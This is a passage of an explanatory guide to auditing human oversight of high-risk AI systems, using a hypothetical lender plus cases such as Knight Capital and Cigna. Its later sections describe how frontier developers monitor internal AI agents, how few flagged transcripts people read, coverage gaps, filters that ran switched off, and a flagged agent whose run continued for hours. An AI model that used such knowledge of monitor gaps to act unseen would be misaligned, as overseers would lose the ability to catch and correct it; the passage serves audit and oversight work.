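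Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, show how easily a scheme can drift towards the checklist end. They translate the Act into 66 verification activities and label each one a control or a test. A "control" here means assurance through process, such as governance or documentation, while a test is an empirical evaluation of how the system behaves. Thirteen of the 66 are tests, including five of the seven for technical robustness. All seven activities under human agency and oversight are controls:

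- manual override
- supervisory control
- strategic governance
- informed consent
- user preferences
- opting in or out
- audit trails

Three of these (consent, preferences and opting out) are more about users' choices than about oversight of the system. The same split appears under robustness, where deliberately causing faults is a test but handing over to a human after a failure is a control.

The activities are worded more strictly than their labels suggest. For manual override, the assessor must confirm that an operator can take control at any time during operation, which is hard to do without asking an operator to try. Buscemi and colleagues also describe controls and tests as complementary, and they invite others to extend the mapping, so the "control" label doesn't imply that oversight can't be tested. But a provider short of time may read "control" as permission to submit a document.

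Their case study, an AI system that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles made by Scania, illustrates the difference. The detector was tested against synthetic attacks. Under the entry for human fallback, low-confidence detections trigger alerts that a person must verify, an arrangement much like the lender's review rule. The case study gives no figure for how often the people verifying alerts catch the detector's mistakes.

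More detailed checklists do not necessarily solve this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions, developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. One question asks which tools help overseers interpret the system's output, and the suggested evidence is output from such tools. That evidence helps fill in the "information shown" part of a claim, but it does not establish that a recruiter understood the explanation.

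In its checklist manual, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has organisations rate their own measures, with separate levels for "Documented and not implemented" and "Documented and Implemented". None of the levels show whether a measure ran all year or caught errors. However, AESIA's non-binding guide to human oversight recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice. In the guide's example, a system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot the mistake and enter the correct range. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a false output in live use could cause harm.

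### Setting the pass mark before seeing the results

Suppose an assessor finds 3 late reviews in a sample of 50, a deviation rate of 6%. The lender fails if the limit is 5% and passes if it is 10%. An assessor who sets the limit after seeing the result is therefore deciding whether the lender passes, perhaps without meaning to.

The choice of sample size can also sway the result. If reviewers skip a required step in 10% of cases, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that the first ten sampled files will show no skipped step. An assessor who is free to stop whenever the results look good could stop there. Instead, the assessor should base the sample size on the deviation rate they are willing to tolerate and the level of confidence required.

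Smaller choices can also decide a result. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined audits of AI safety benchmarks and found that the conclusions could result from implementation details that the published numbers didn't show. When they applied a six-point check to their own results, none qualified as confirmatory. Their case study was small, covering two models and five benchmarks, but a similar problem could arise at the lender. Someone has to decide whether a review completed two minutes after the letter went out counts as a deviation, and whether to exclude files from the week of a software failure. The plan should set such definitions and exclusions in advance. If the assessor has to change the plan later, the report should give the reason and the result under the original plan.

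The pass mark depends on the claim. A software rule should hold every time, so one unexplained failure disproves it. People make mistakes, so claims about them need a tolerance, which the lender can work out from the harm it is prepared to accept. Suppose 600 of the 30,000 files reviewed each year contain a wrongful refusal, and the lender will accept at most 150 of these getting past its reviewers. The reviewers must then catch at least 450, or 75%. These figures are also invented, and a regulator might well find 150 too many, but stating the limit lets the regulator challenge it.

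### The lender's test plan

The plan lists, for each claim, a test method and a result that would prove the claim false. The assessor enters the sample sizes and numerical limits in the plan and dates it before collecting any results.

| Claim | Method | Result that would prove it false | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software holds back every proposed refusal below 0.80 | Inspect the live setting and its history; send probes on both sides of 0.80 | A different threshold at any time in the period, or a probe below 0.80 that misses the queue | Hours for the setting, days for the probes |
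| A reviewer decides before the letter leaves | Sample records from the whole year | More late or missing reviews than the limit allows | Matching review logs with letters |
| Reviewers see the documents they need | Observe reviewers at work | Required documents that a reviewer cannot open | A day or more on site |
| Reviewers may override without asking a manager | Interview reviewers separately; sample overrides | A reviewer who needs permission, confirmed by records or a second account | A few hours of interviews |
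| The letter follows the reviewer's decision | Probe with an override; sample past overrides | A letter that follows the model instead | Preparing and removing probes |
| Reviewers catch wrongful refusals | Seed errors | A catch rate below the agreed mark | Expert time to establish the right answers |
| Suspected malfunctions reach the senior panel within 24 hours | Sample past reports; send a test report | More late or lost reports than the limit allows, or a lost test report | Little, unless there were few real reports |
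| The duty manager on any shift can stop the system within 15 minutes | Inspect logins; inject a fault in a copy; time a planned stop of the live system | A duty manager without a login, or an automated decision after the limit | Interrupted lending and staff time |

The assessor should inspect the settings first, because a wrong setting changes what the later tests mean. If the live threshold is 0.70, refusals with confidence between 0.70 and 0.80 never entered the queue. A sample drawn only from the review log would miss them, and the reviewers could appear to have followed the procedure perfectly.

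## Checking the configuration and following cases through the system

The hypothetical lender's written procedure sets the confidence threshold for review at 0.80, but the live software uses 0.70. Someone lowered the threshold to clear a backlog of files awaiting review. A configuration review should find the change, because the assessor compares the running system's settings with the documents.

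### Finding the version in use

A company may keep several copies of the same system, such as one for development, one for testing and one for customers, and their settings can differ. An IT department asked for "the configuration" may send the wrong one in good faith. It is safer to start from a recent decision, such as a refusal letter an applicant received last week, and trace it back to the server, software version and model version that produced it. If the live system runs on several servers, the assessor needs the version on each.

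Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost over $460 million in 2012 after its staff installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The servers ran the automated router that sent customers' orders to the stock market. The eighth server, which a technician had missed, still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once activated that function. On the morning of 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. While looking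 for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven updated servers, which activated the old function there as well.

Knight had reviewed its controls beforehand, as the market access rules required. The SEC found that the initial review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Later reviews did not consider whether Knight needed controls over installing software, and its written description of its controls was incomplete and partly wrong. Knight had no procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, although such a check could have caught the missed server.

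That check would have had to cover all eight servers, because someone who examined one at random would have had a seven in eight chance of seeing the correct software. To compare many servers quickly, the assessor can ask an administrator to calculate a checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, on each server. If two servers give different checksums for the same file, their copies differ.

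### Reading the live settings

The assessor then extracts the settings that determine which cases people see and what happens if nobody acts.

| Setting | What could be wrong at the lender |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A value other than 0.80, or a different value for one type of loan |
| Routing rule | An exception that lets some refusals skip the queue, such as repeat applications |
| Feature switch | Review turned off for applications from the mobile app |
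| Alert recipients | Malfunction alerts going to a former employee or an unread mailbox |
| Time-out | Files leaving the queue after 48 hours, reviewed or not |
| Default action | The system sending the proposed letter when a time-out expires |

Some of these settings are dangerous only in combination. If review times out after 48 hours and the system then sends the letter by default, any longer backlog would produce unreviewed refusals, even if nobody had changed the threshold. The assessor should also find out what the system does when the confidence value is missing, and whether it rounds the value before comparing it with the threshold, since rounding 0.796 up to 0.80 would let that refusal skip review.

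Screenshots are poor evidence for any of this because they may come from the test copy, and whoever took them chose the screen and the moment. The assessor should instead watch an administrator export the settings from the live system, and note the time and the server. Even then, the exported settings may differ from those in use if the program loads its settings only when it restarts. As a quick cross-check, the assessor can look up last week's refusals with confidence between 0.70 and 0.80 in the decision log and see whether they entered the queue; at the lender, none of them did.

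A rule can also be correct but rely on the wrong data. Starling, a British online bank, automatically screened its customers against the official list of people under financial sanctions. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the British financial regulator, the system had used only a fraction of that list since 2017. *Enforcement Watch*, a summary by the law firm Foot Anstey, reports that the system compared customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people listed, because it included only those with British citizenship or residence. By the time a review established the cause in January 2023, the screening had produced no alerts about individual customers for seven months. An assessor should check what data a control uses if it never finds anything, even though there may be nothing to find.

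### Comparing the document, the approval and the live system

For each setting, the assessor compares the value in the written procedure, the value the responsible managers approved, and the value in the live system. Security specialists call the approved value a baseline, and NIST's *September 2011 ITL Bulletin* (2011) summarises guidance on monitoring systems for accidental departures from it.

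The pattern of disagreement suggests the cause. If the approved and live values match but the procedure differs, the procedure is probably out of date. If the live value differs from the other two, somebody changed it without approval or an installation went wrong. At the lender, the procedure and the approved settings both give 0.80, but the live system uses 0.70. Whatever the reason, this disproves the claim that the software holds back every proposed refusal below 0.80.

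The assessor also needs the change history for the whole period, showing who made and approved each change and when. Had the lender restored 0.80 a week before the visit, all three versions would have matched, and the assessor could have found the gap only in the history. The history must cover the settings as well as the program. Under the PCAOB's standard, financial auditors may sometimes rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they verify that it has not changed, but the standard warns that such a control may depend on tables and parameters. The lender's routing program could be identical to last year's and still use a different number because someone had changed its settings file.

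If the software keeps no history, the assessor can partly reconstruct it from the decision log. The lender expects almost 600 reviews a week, so the highest confidence among the refusals sent to review should be just under 0.80 every week. If it falls to just under 0.70 and stays there, the threshold probably changed in the week it fell. The assessor should group cases by the date of the model's decision, because backlogged files may wait weeks for a reviewer.

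The assessor then counts the refusals issued since the change with confidence from 0.70 up to 0.80. Each applicant refused in this range received a letter without the review the procedure promised. Managers could easily have missed this, because their monthly figures would have shown a shrinking queue and reviewers catching up.

U.S. Bank made a similar trade for several years by capping the number of alerts from its software for spotting money laundering, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a decision by the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. The caps let the bank employ fewer investigators. In a case with the U.S. Department of Justice, its parent company accepted that the bank had based the caps on staffing levels and resources.

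The bank had good evidence that the caps were too low. Its investigators regularly sampled alerts just beyond the cut-off, and in November 2011 staff concluded that about half of the transactions in these samples over the previous year had led to a report of suspicious activity. The bank kept the caps and stopped the testing in April 2012. FinCEN also found that the chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. An assessor should therefore ask about discontinued tests as well as current ones, and should not rely on the compliance department's summary of the settings.

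The lender's assessor could use the same kind of test by having an expert re-examine two samples of refusals, one between 0.70 and 0.80 and the other just above 0.80. The first would help show how much harm the unapproved change did. The second would show whether the approved threshold was sensible, which comparing settings cannot establish.

### Models that change on another company's servers

Many AI products send part of their work to a language model that another company hosts, and their own settings may contain little more than the model's name. Suppose the lender's system used a hosted model to read payslips. If the host replaced that model, the lender's settings would still match and its change history would be empty, but the confidence values could shift. If they rose, fewer refusals would fall below the threshold and reach a reviewer.

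*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented names that customers could use to stay on a particular version. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in its safety evaluation. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. The assessor should therefore check whether the lender's configuration names a fixed version or uses a general name that the host can switch to a different version.

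A fixed model name reduces the problem but may not remove it. For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) sent the same set of prompts about investing in start-ups to a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, varying the founder's name and university within the set to measure bias. The overall pattern of bias had changed, although none of the nine individual effects changed significantly under the stricter analysis. The cause is unknown, and the 2025 responses included no record of which model had produced them.

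Other changes are better documented. On 8 October 2026, Google stated in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model in July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same underlying weights. Facchini also read the terms of six hosting companies and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model.

When a company relies on an outside service, the PCAOB has auditors ask the company's managers about changes since the service was last tested. The managers may not know whether a hosted model has changed. The assessor can read the host's changelog for the whole period and check whether the lender records the model version returned with each response. A more direct method is to run a fixed set of old applications through the system every month and compare the confidence values and routing with earlier results. Because a model's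 answers can vary from run to run, the first measurement should include several runs.

Researchers have also developed specialised tests. The one in *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for a substituted model using 200 requests, which cost under $0.16 in usage charges. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports detecting changes as small as a single step of further training, but the method works only if the service returns the probabilities behind the model's words. In *KBF* (2026), 7 of 28 services that resell model access gave answers statistically inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer, so lenders that buy through a reseller have particular reason to check. The contract should permit this testing, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine model companies had terms that restricted benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

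### Checking who can do what

To check permissions, the assessor exports the list of accounts and their rights from the live system and compares it with the staff list and the duty rota.

Each of the six reviewers needs the right to override. Checking all six accounts is worthwhile because an administrator may have given a new reviewer a trainee's rights and forgotten to extend them.

Finding out who can bypass review takes longer, since these people are often not reviewers. An administrator may be able to release a whole batch of letters, or several people may share an account that can. Whoever lowered the lender's threshold could change a live setting without a second person's approval, so the assessor should find out who else can. The assessor should also find out who can edit the log, since a reviewer with that access could add a missing review afterwards. Buscemi and colleagues include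 tamper-evident logs among their checks for human oversight.

For the stop function, the assessor goes through the rota shift by shift and checks that each named duty manager has an active account with the right to stop the system. A job title or an account whose password expired months ago isn't enough. The assessor still needs a live test to check whether the stop function works, and separate interviews with reviewers to find out whether managers tolerate people using their rights in the software.

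### Following one case from application to letter

In a walkthrough, the assessor follows a single real case through the whole process. The PCAOB describes the method for financial audits: the auditor traces a transaction from its origin to the company's records, using the same documents and technology as the staff, and questions them at the important steps. At the lender, the assessor picks a completed case from the decision log and asks each person involved to show what they do:

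1. Whoever handles incoming applications shows what the applicant submitted and how it reached the file.
2. An administrator shows the model's output, its confidence and the rule that routed the case.
3. The reviewer opens the file, shows which documents they consult, and explains how they would override the proposal.
4. Whoever manages the letters shows that the one sent matches the reviewer's decision.
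5. The assessor compares the recorded names and times with what these people have described.

The assessor should choose the case, because the lender would naturally offer a tidy one. A refusal with confidence 0.62 would pass through all five steps without revealing the wrong threshold, but one with confidence 0.74 would never reach the third step, which would expose the error within the hour. It makes sense to follow at least one case on each side of 0.80, including some close to it, and one that a reviewer overrode.

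Assessors often learn more by asking about unusual situations than by watching the demonstration. They might ask a reviewer what happens when a payslip won't open, or when the queue is longer than the team can clear. An honest answer to the second question could have revealed the lender's backlog, and perhaps the change that cleared it, before anyone exported any settings.

The PCAOB considers walkthroughs ordinarily sufficient for judging a control's design. Depending on the risk, they can also provide enough evidence that the control operated, but a few cases out of 30,000 are weak evidence that human review operated throughout a year.

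Correct settings do not show that people pay attention. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's losses, its system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error involving the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the SEC found that staff generally did not review them. Senior staff noticed the positions building up after the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, so staff had to know the limits already. At the lender, the assessor can confirm that malfunction alerts go to the duty manager on shift, but cannot tell from the list of recipients whether that manager opens them.

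## Sampling records of reviews, overrides and escalations

The hypothetical lender's review log for the year has 24,000 entries, but its procedure should have produced 30,000. An assessor who read only the entries would not notice the gap, because the missing reviews have no entries. The assessor therefore has to check that the log is complete before sampling from it.

### Checking that the log is complete

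This check needs a count that is independent of the log and the people who keep it. At the lender, the assessor could use invoices from the credit reference agency, which charges for each applicant it looks up, and from the printing firm, which charges for each letter. The agency's count should be close to the 120,000 applications in the decision log. The assessor then lists every proposed refusal in the decision log with a confidence below 0.80 and looks for its application number in the review log. Of these 30,000 refusals, 24,000 have a review entry. The other 6,000 all have a confidence between 0.70 and 0.80, the range in which the changed threshold let refusals skip review.

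Comparing totals would not be enough. If a software fault had recorded 6,000 reviews twice, the log would have had the expected 30,000 entries even though 6,000 applicants had received no review.

The assessor also has to test in both directions. To test from records to events, the assessor picks entries from the review log and looks for signs that the review took place, such as a real application, a reviewer who was on shift that day and a letter that matches the decision. This can expose duplicate or invented entries. To test from events to records, the assessor picks refusals and looks for their review entries, which exposes missing ones. The lender passes the first test, since all 24,000 entries belong to real applications. It fails the second because one in five of the refusals due for review has no entry. A random sample of 20 refusals due for review would have about a 99% chance of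 including at least one with no entry.

A fault can disable a control and its log together. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested the models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. No flagged exchange reached a reviewer, so an assessor who sampled the log would have found nothing wrong.

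Anthropic later had one of its models scan every message that a person had sent in the raw transcripts. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers tried to draw out harmful answers. Staff read all 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potentially dual uses. This test went from events to records, and it was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed.

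### How many records to read

Once the log is complete, or the assessor knows what is missing from it, sampling can begin. Suppose reviewers leave out a required step, such as signing the entry, in a share *p* of reviews. The chance that one randomly chosen review has no deviation is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them have none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor wants that chance to be small if *p* is as high as the tolerable rate. For 95% confidence, "small" means 5% at most. Solving for *n* gives:

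n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate)

For 95% confidence and a tolerable deviation rate of 5%, the minimum sample size is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4, so the assessor needs 59 reviews with no deviations.

A plan that allows one deviation needs a larger sample. The assessor adds the chance of exactly one deviation, *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none, and finds the smallest *n* that keeps the total at or below 5%. For a tolerable rate of 5%, the smallest *n* is 93.

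| Tolerable rate | Sample size if no deviations are allowed | Sample size if one is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

*All at 95% confidence.*

The larger sample is often worth the extra reading because it is less likely to lead assessors to fail a control that works well. If the lender's reviewers skipped the step in only 1% of cases, a sample of 59 reviews would still have a 45% chance of containing at least one deviation, which would fail the control. With 93 reviews and one deviation allowed, the chance of failing drops to 24%.

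The assessor has to choose between the two plans in advance. If the assessor finds one deviation in 59 records and then reads 34 more, passing the lender if those are clean, a lender with a true deviation rate of 5% gets a second chance to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

A small sample with no deviations is only weak evidence that deviations are rare. Thirty clean cases rule out only deviation rates above about 9.5%, because at that rate there is still a 5% chance of seeing none in 30. At that rate, about 2,280 of the lender's 24,000 logged reviews would be defective. A similar limit applies to the 30 exercises that Anthropic's staff read out of 378. Even if all 30 were clean, they could not rule out misuse in as many as 34 of the others. But Anthropic also knew that the exercises came from deliberate testing, which gave it another reason not to worry much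 about them.

The formula does not include the size of the log. As long as the sample is a small part of the log, an assessor can learn almost as much about 24,000 reviews as about 2,400 by checking 59 of them. For a short list, such as a year's 40 malfunction reports, it's simpler to read them all.

The calculation assumes that every review had the same chance of selection, so the assessor should draw the application numbers with a random number generator. If a selected file is missing, the assessor should count it as a deviation unless the lender can find it or explain its absence. Replacing it with the next file would hide a possible deviation.

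### Dividing the log into groups

A single random sample can easily miss small groups that matter. The lender's reviewers overrode the model 48 times in 24,000 reviews, and a random sample of 59 reviews has only about an 11% chance of including any of those overrides. To avoid this, the assessor can stratify the log, which means dividing it into groups and sampling each separately. For example, the assessor can group reviews by reviewer, month, loan type, or whether the reviewer agreed with the model or overrode it.

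Stratifying requires a larger sample if the assessor wants a conclusion about every group. The six reviewers handled about 4,000 logged cases each, so a random sample of 59 would contain roughly ten per reviewer. Ten cases with no deviations would rule out only deviation rates above about 26%. A reviewer who skipped the step in every fifth case would still have about a one in nine chance of going undetected. To reach a separate conclusion about each reviewer at the 5% limit, the assessor would need 59 cases per reviewer, or 354 in total.

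Results from different groups also need to be weighted by each group's share of the log. Suppose the assessor reads all 48 overrides and finds that 12 lack a written reason, then finds no missing reasons in 59 sampled agreements. Pooling the two would give 12 in 107, or 11%. But overrides make up only 0.2% of the log, so those 12 cases add 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate of missing reasons.

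The assessor should read all rare and severe cases rather than a sample. At the lender these include every override, every report to the senior panel, every use of the stop function and every complaint the lender upheld. A tolerable rate makes little sense for these cases. If the duty manager tried to stop the system twice in a year and failed once, finding 59 ordinary reviews in order would not be reassuring. Reading every case is also practical, since the 48 overrides take about 14 hours at 18 minutes each. The assessor can use them to check whether each letter followed the reviewer's decision and whether a manager had to approve it first.

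### Deciding the cases again

All 59 reviews in the lender's sample have a reviewer's signature and a date, so the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of logged reviews lack a signature or date. The sample doesn't cover the 6,000 refusals that never entered the log, and it provides very little evidence about whether the reviewers noticed anything. Financial auditors face much the same problem when the control they are testing is a manager's review of a report.

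The assessor can go further by re-performing decisions. For the lender, an experienced loan officer from outside the review team takes 200 randomly chosen files from the 24,000 and decides each one again. The officer needs the documents as they stood on the day of the original decision, because a payslip that arrived a week later would make a reasonable refusal look wrong. The officer also needs the lending policy in force that day. If the policy allowed either approval or refusal, the model's proposal was not an error.

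The officer should not see the model's proposal, its confidence or the reviewer's decision until the officer has formed a view of the case. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict first no longer makes mistakes independently of the machine. An officer who first sees a refusal, for example, will probably look for reasons to refuse.

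Even a blind second look is not fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem uses an established model in which the share of files with an undetected error equals the product of the model's and the checker's average error rates plus their covariance, which measures how much the two rates rise and fall together. Suppose half the files are easy, and on these the model gets 2% wrong and the checker misses 10% of those errors. On the hard half, the model gets 6% wrong and the checker misses 50% of those errors. Multiplying the averages (4% and 30%) gives an undetected error in 1.2% of all files. The true figure is 1.6%, a third more, because the model makes more errors on the files where the checker misses more of them. The loan officer may likewise miss some of the model's hardest errors, so re-performance can understate the error rate.

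The officer can also wrongly fault correct proposals. If this happened with 2% of them, a sample of 200 would contain about four false alarms. Having a second officer decide the disputed files blind, mixed in with some undisputed ones, removes many of these.

Ghanem's argument is a reason to be cautious about replacing the 60 hours of reading with a second AI model that decides the files again. Models from different companies may have learned from overlapping data, and two models that share a weakness can agree on the same wrong answer. Ghanem also hypothesizes more broadly that models which build, defend and test software all fail together, but says nobody has yet measured this directly. A second model can still help select files for a person to read, as one did when Anthropic scanned its transcripts.

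### What 48 overrides can reveal

Re-performance showed that 8 of the 200 sampled model proposals were wrong, or 4% (95% confidence interval about 1.7% to 7.7%). Reviewers overrode the model in only 48 of 24,000 cases, or 0.2%. Even if all 48 overrides were right, these two results limit the share of wrong proposals that reviewers could have caught among the cases that reached them.

| Share of proposals that were wrong | Wrong proposals in 24,000 | Most that 48 overrides could have caught |
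|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (lower end) | about 410 | about 12% |
| 4% (estimate) | 960 | 5% |
| 7.7% (upper end) | about 1,850 | under 3% |

The test plan required reviewers to catch 75% of wrongful refusals and let no more than 150 through in a year. Even at the lower end of the interval, about 360 got through. If the 48 overrides were 75% of the wrong proposals, the queue contained only 64 wrong proposals all year. A random sample of 200 would then have included about 0.5 wrong proposals on average, but the assessor found eight. Even if that count is halved to allow for the officer's mistakes, reviewers caught an estimated 10% of wrongful refusals at most.

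The ceiling is so low because the number of overrides is a full count, not an estimate. The assessor would have learned much less by looking only at what the reviewers did with the eight wrong proposals. If the reviewers had confirmed all eight, that result alone would rule out only detection rates above about 31%.

The lender deserves a chance to explain this result before the assessor reports it. Its best defence would be that reviewers correct errors without recording an override. For example, a reviewer might notice a missing payslip and send the file back, and the model might then rescore it and propose approval. The log would show no override, even though the reviewer had prevented a wrongful refusal. To test this, the assessor can count the returned files whose outcome changed. At the estimated error rate, the lender would need to find about 670 such corrections to reach 75%.

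### Review times and the dispute over Cigna

The quickest timing check is to compare the amount of work with the hours available. The lender's log passes, because 24,000 reviews among six people over 220 days is about 18 per person per day, which leaves about 23 minutes for each review.

The reviews at Cigna that ProPublica described would fail this test. According to an internal spreadsheet, a single medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for eight hours a day over about 40 working days, each refusal would have taken under ten seconds on average. Cigna's doctors as a group averaged 1.2 seconds per case, which fits what a former Cigna doctor told reporters: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." The company also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases,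 so it had the data an assessor would want but used them to track speed.

Cigna disputes this account. In a press release, Cigna Healthcare (2023) describes the process, PxDx, as software that matches billing codes with diagnosis codes and involves no AI or algorithm. The company says the check denies nobody care because it takes place after treatment, and that refusals make up less than 1% of its claims. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* adds that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. The treating doctor can appeal or resubmit the claim with a new code. Patients sued, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that the company blamed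 the lawsuits on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of PxDx.

Both accounts could be mostly true. The 94% figure covers payments, which nobody accused the doctors of rushing, while the 1.2-second figure covers refusals. Neither of Cigna's statements gives a review time. The main disagreement is over what the doctors' review was supposed to be. A doctor may be able to confirm in a second that two codes don't match, but can't judge that quickly whether a patient needed a test. ProPublica reports that many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and regulators told its reporters that they expect that doctor to examine the patient's records. One patient appealed the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test, and Cigna paid after an outside doctor found the test medically necessary, seven months after it was done.

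Before calling a review too short, an assessor has to establish what the reviewer was supposed to do in that time. It is also useful to compare review times with management's targets. An article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, reports that Cigna dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise treatment in advance. Some medical directors objected that they couldn't do the job well in that time. If most of a team's reviews finish just inside such a target, the reviewers may be limiting their time to meet it.

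An average review time can hide rushed reviews. If nineteen files are closed after ten seconds each and one is left open for six hours, the average is about 18 minutes, which is what the lender's procedure allows for. The assessor should look at each reviewer's median and shortest times, and check whether anyone had several files open at once. Records of which documents the reviewer opened are better evidence, because a reviewer who didn't open the payslips can't have checked the income.

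### Suspicious patterns and their innocent explanations

Re-performance covers only 200 files, but a computer can search the whole log for odd patterns in an afternoon. Each pattern below has an ordinary explanation that the assessor should rule out, and none of them proves misconduct.

| Pattern | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews lasting a few seconds | Nobody read the file | The reviewer read it in another program, or the applicant clearly failed a fixed rule | Records of opened documents; the rule |
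| The same comment on hundreds of files | Reviewers paste it without thinking | The form offers a short list of standard reasons | Whether the comment fits each file |
| Review entries dated after the letter | Someone filled in the log later | Staff used paper during an outage, or two computers' clocks disagree | The paper notes; whether the gap is constant |
| A reviewer who never overrides | The reviewer always accepts the model's answer | That reviewer receives only simple cases | Re-performing some of that reviewer's cases |
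| Escalations with no outcome | The panel ignored them | The panel replied by phone or merged duplicate reports | Minutes; whether the fault continued |

Reviewers' comments can help show whether they read the files. A standard phrase such as "income too low" may be accurate in 300 files. If it also appears on a file that the model proposed to refuse for missing identification, the reviewer probably didn't read that file. The assessor can search all 24,000 entries for such mismatches, then read the files behind them.

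Late entries matter even when the explanation is innocent. If a reviewer decided on paper before the letter went out and typed up the decision the next day, the review took place, but the lender may not be able to prove it. An entry written weeks later, shortly before the assessor's visit, may be fabricated evidence, which cybersecurity assessors have their own methods for investigating.

Escalations need their own completeness test, because the senior panel's list contains only the reports that reached it. The assessor should also search support tickets, complaints and reviewers' emails for suspected malfunctions and check whether each appears on the list. The 24-hour limit should run from when a reviewer first noticed the problem. If the lender counts from when someone filled in the form, a report that sat in a supervisor's inbox for a week could still appear to be on time.

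An escalation that reaches the panel in time does not by itself fix the problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the delay into three parts: from the AI system's action to the warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from that review to a remedy. The report illustrates this with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. A monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. A log that recorded only the first two steps would make the response look very fast. For each escalation, the lender's assessor should therefore find out when the faulty decisions stopped and what happened to the applicants who had already received one.

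### How much people read at frontier developers

The companies that develop the most capable AI models have to oversee far more activity than the lender does. They run large numbers of AI agents internally, mostly to write code and do research, and use other AI systems to monitor them. People read only a small selection of what these monitors flag.

Pistillo and colleagues combine figures from two of Anthropic's own reports and find that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the weekly total is roughly 50 to 100 million, and people read at most about one in a million of these.

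The OpenAI figure in the same report has a different denominator. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the company's published data that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' trajectories (the records of what an agent did during a task) for human review. This is a share of all trajectories, not of flags, so comparing it with Anthropic's 0.05% would make OpenAI's human review look much less extensive than the figures justify.

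Monitoring may also leave some activity unchecked. According to an ai.rud.is blog post (2026) on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's monitors checked 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only about 0.02% of traffic outside the main categories. Anthropic has since reported nearly complete coverage, though only for its most-used internal platform. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data so they can monitor such figures.

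A tiny share of flags read by people is not necessarily a failure, since most flags may be false alarms and Anthropic filters and summarises them automatically before choosing which ones people see. But the 50 transcripts are the ones the filter rated most worrying, so the sampling formula could not be applied to the rest even if all 50 were harmless. It is unclear how well the filter chooses, since Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate either its summaries or the human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

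An assessor could get some evidence about the filter by randomly sampling the flags it discarded. If people read 299 of them and found no real problem, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of that week's discarded flags were real problems. The filter could still have missed almost 1,000 problems that week. At 50 transcripts a week, reading the sample would take about six weeks.

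## Sending test cases and causing faults in the running system

The hypothetical lender's records show how its oversight handled the cases that came up during the year. The assessor can also create a test case, called a probe, and send it through the ordinary channel to see how the oversight handles it. Because the assessor designed the probe, they know in advance what should happen to it, which is rarely true of a sampled record. In fault injection, the assessor deliberately causes a breakdown, such as a lost data connection, to see how the oversight responds.

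### Trigger cases and matched cases

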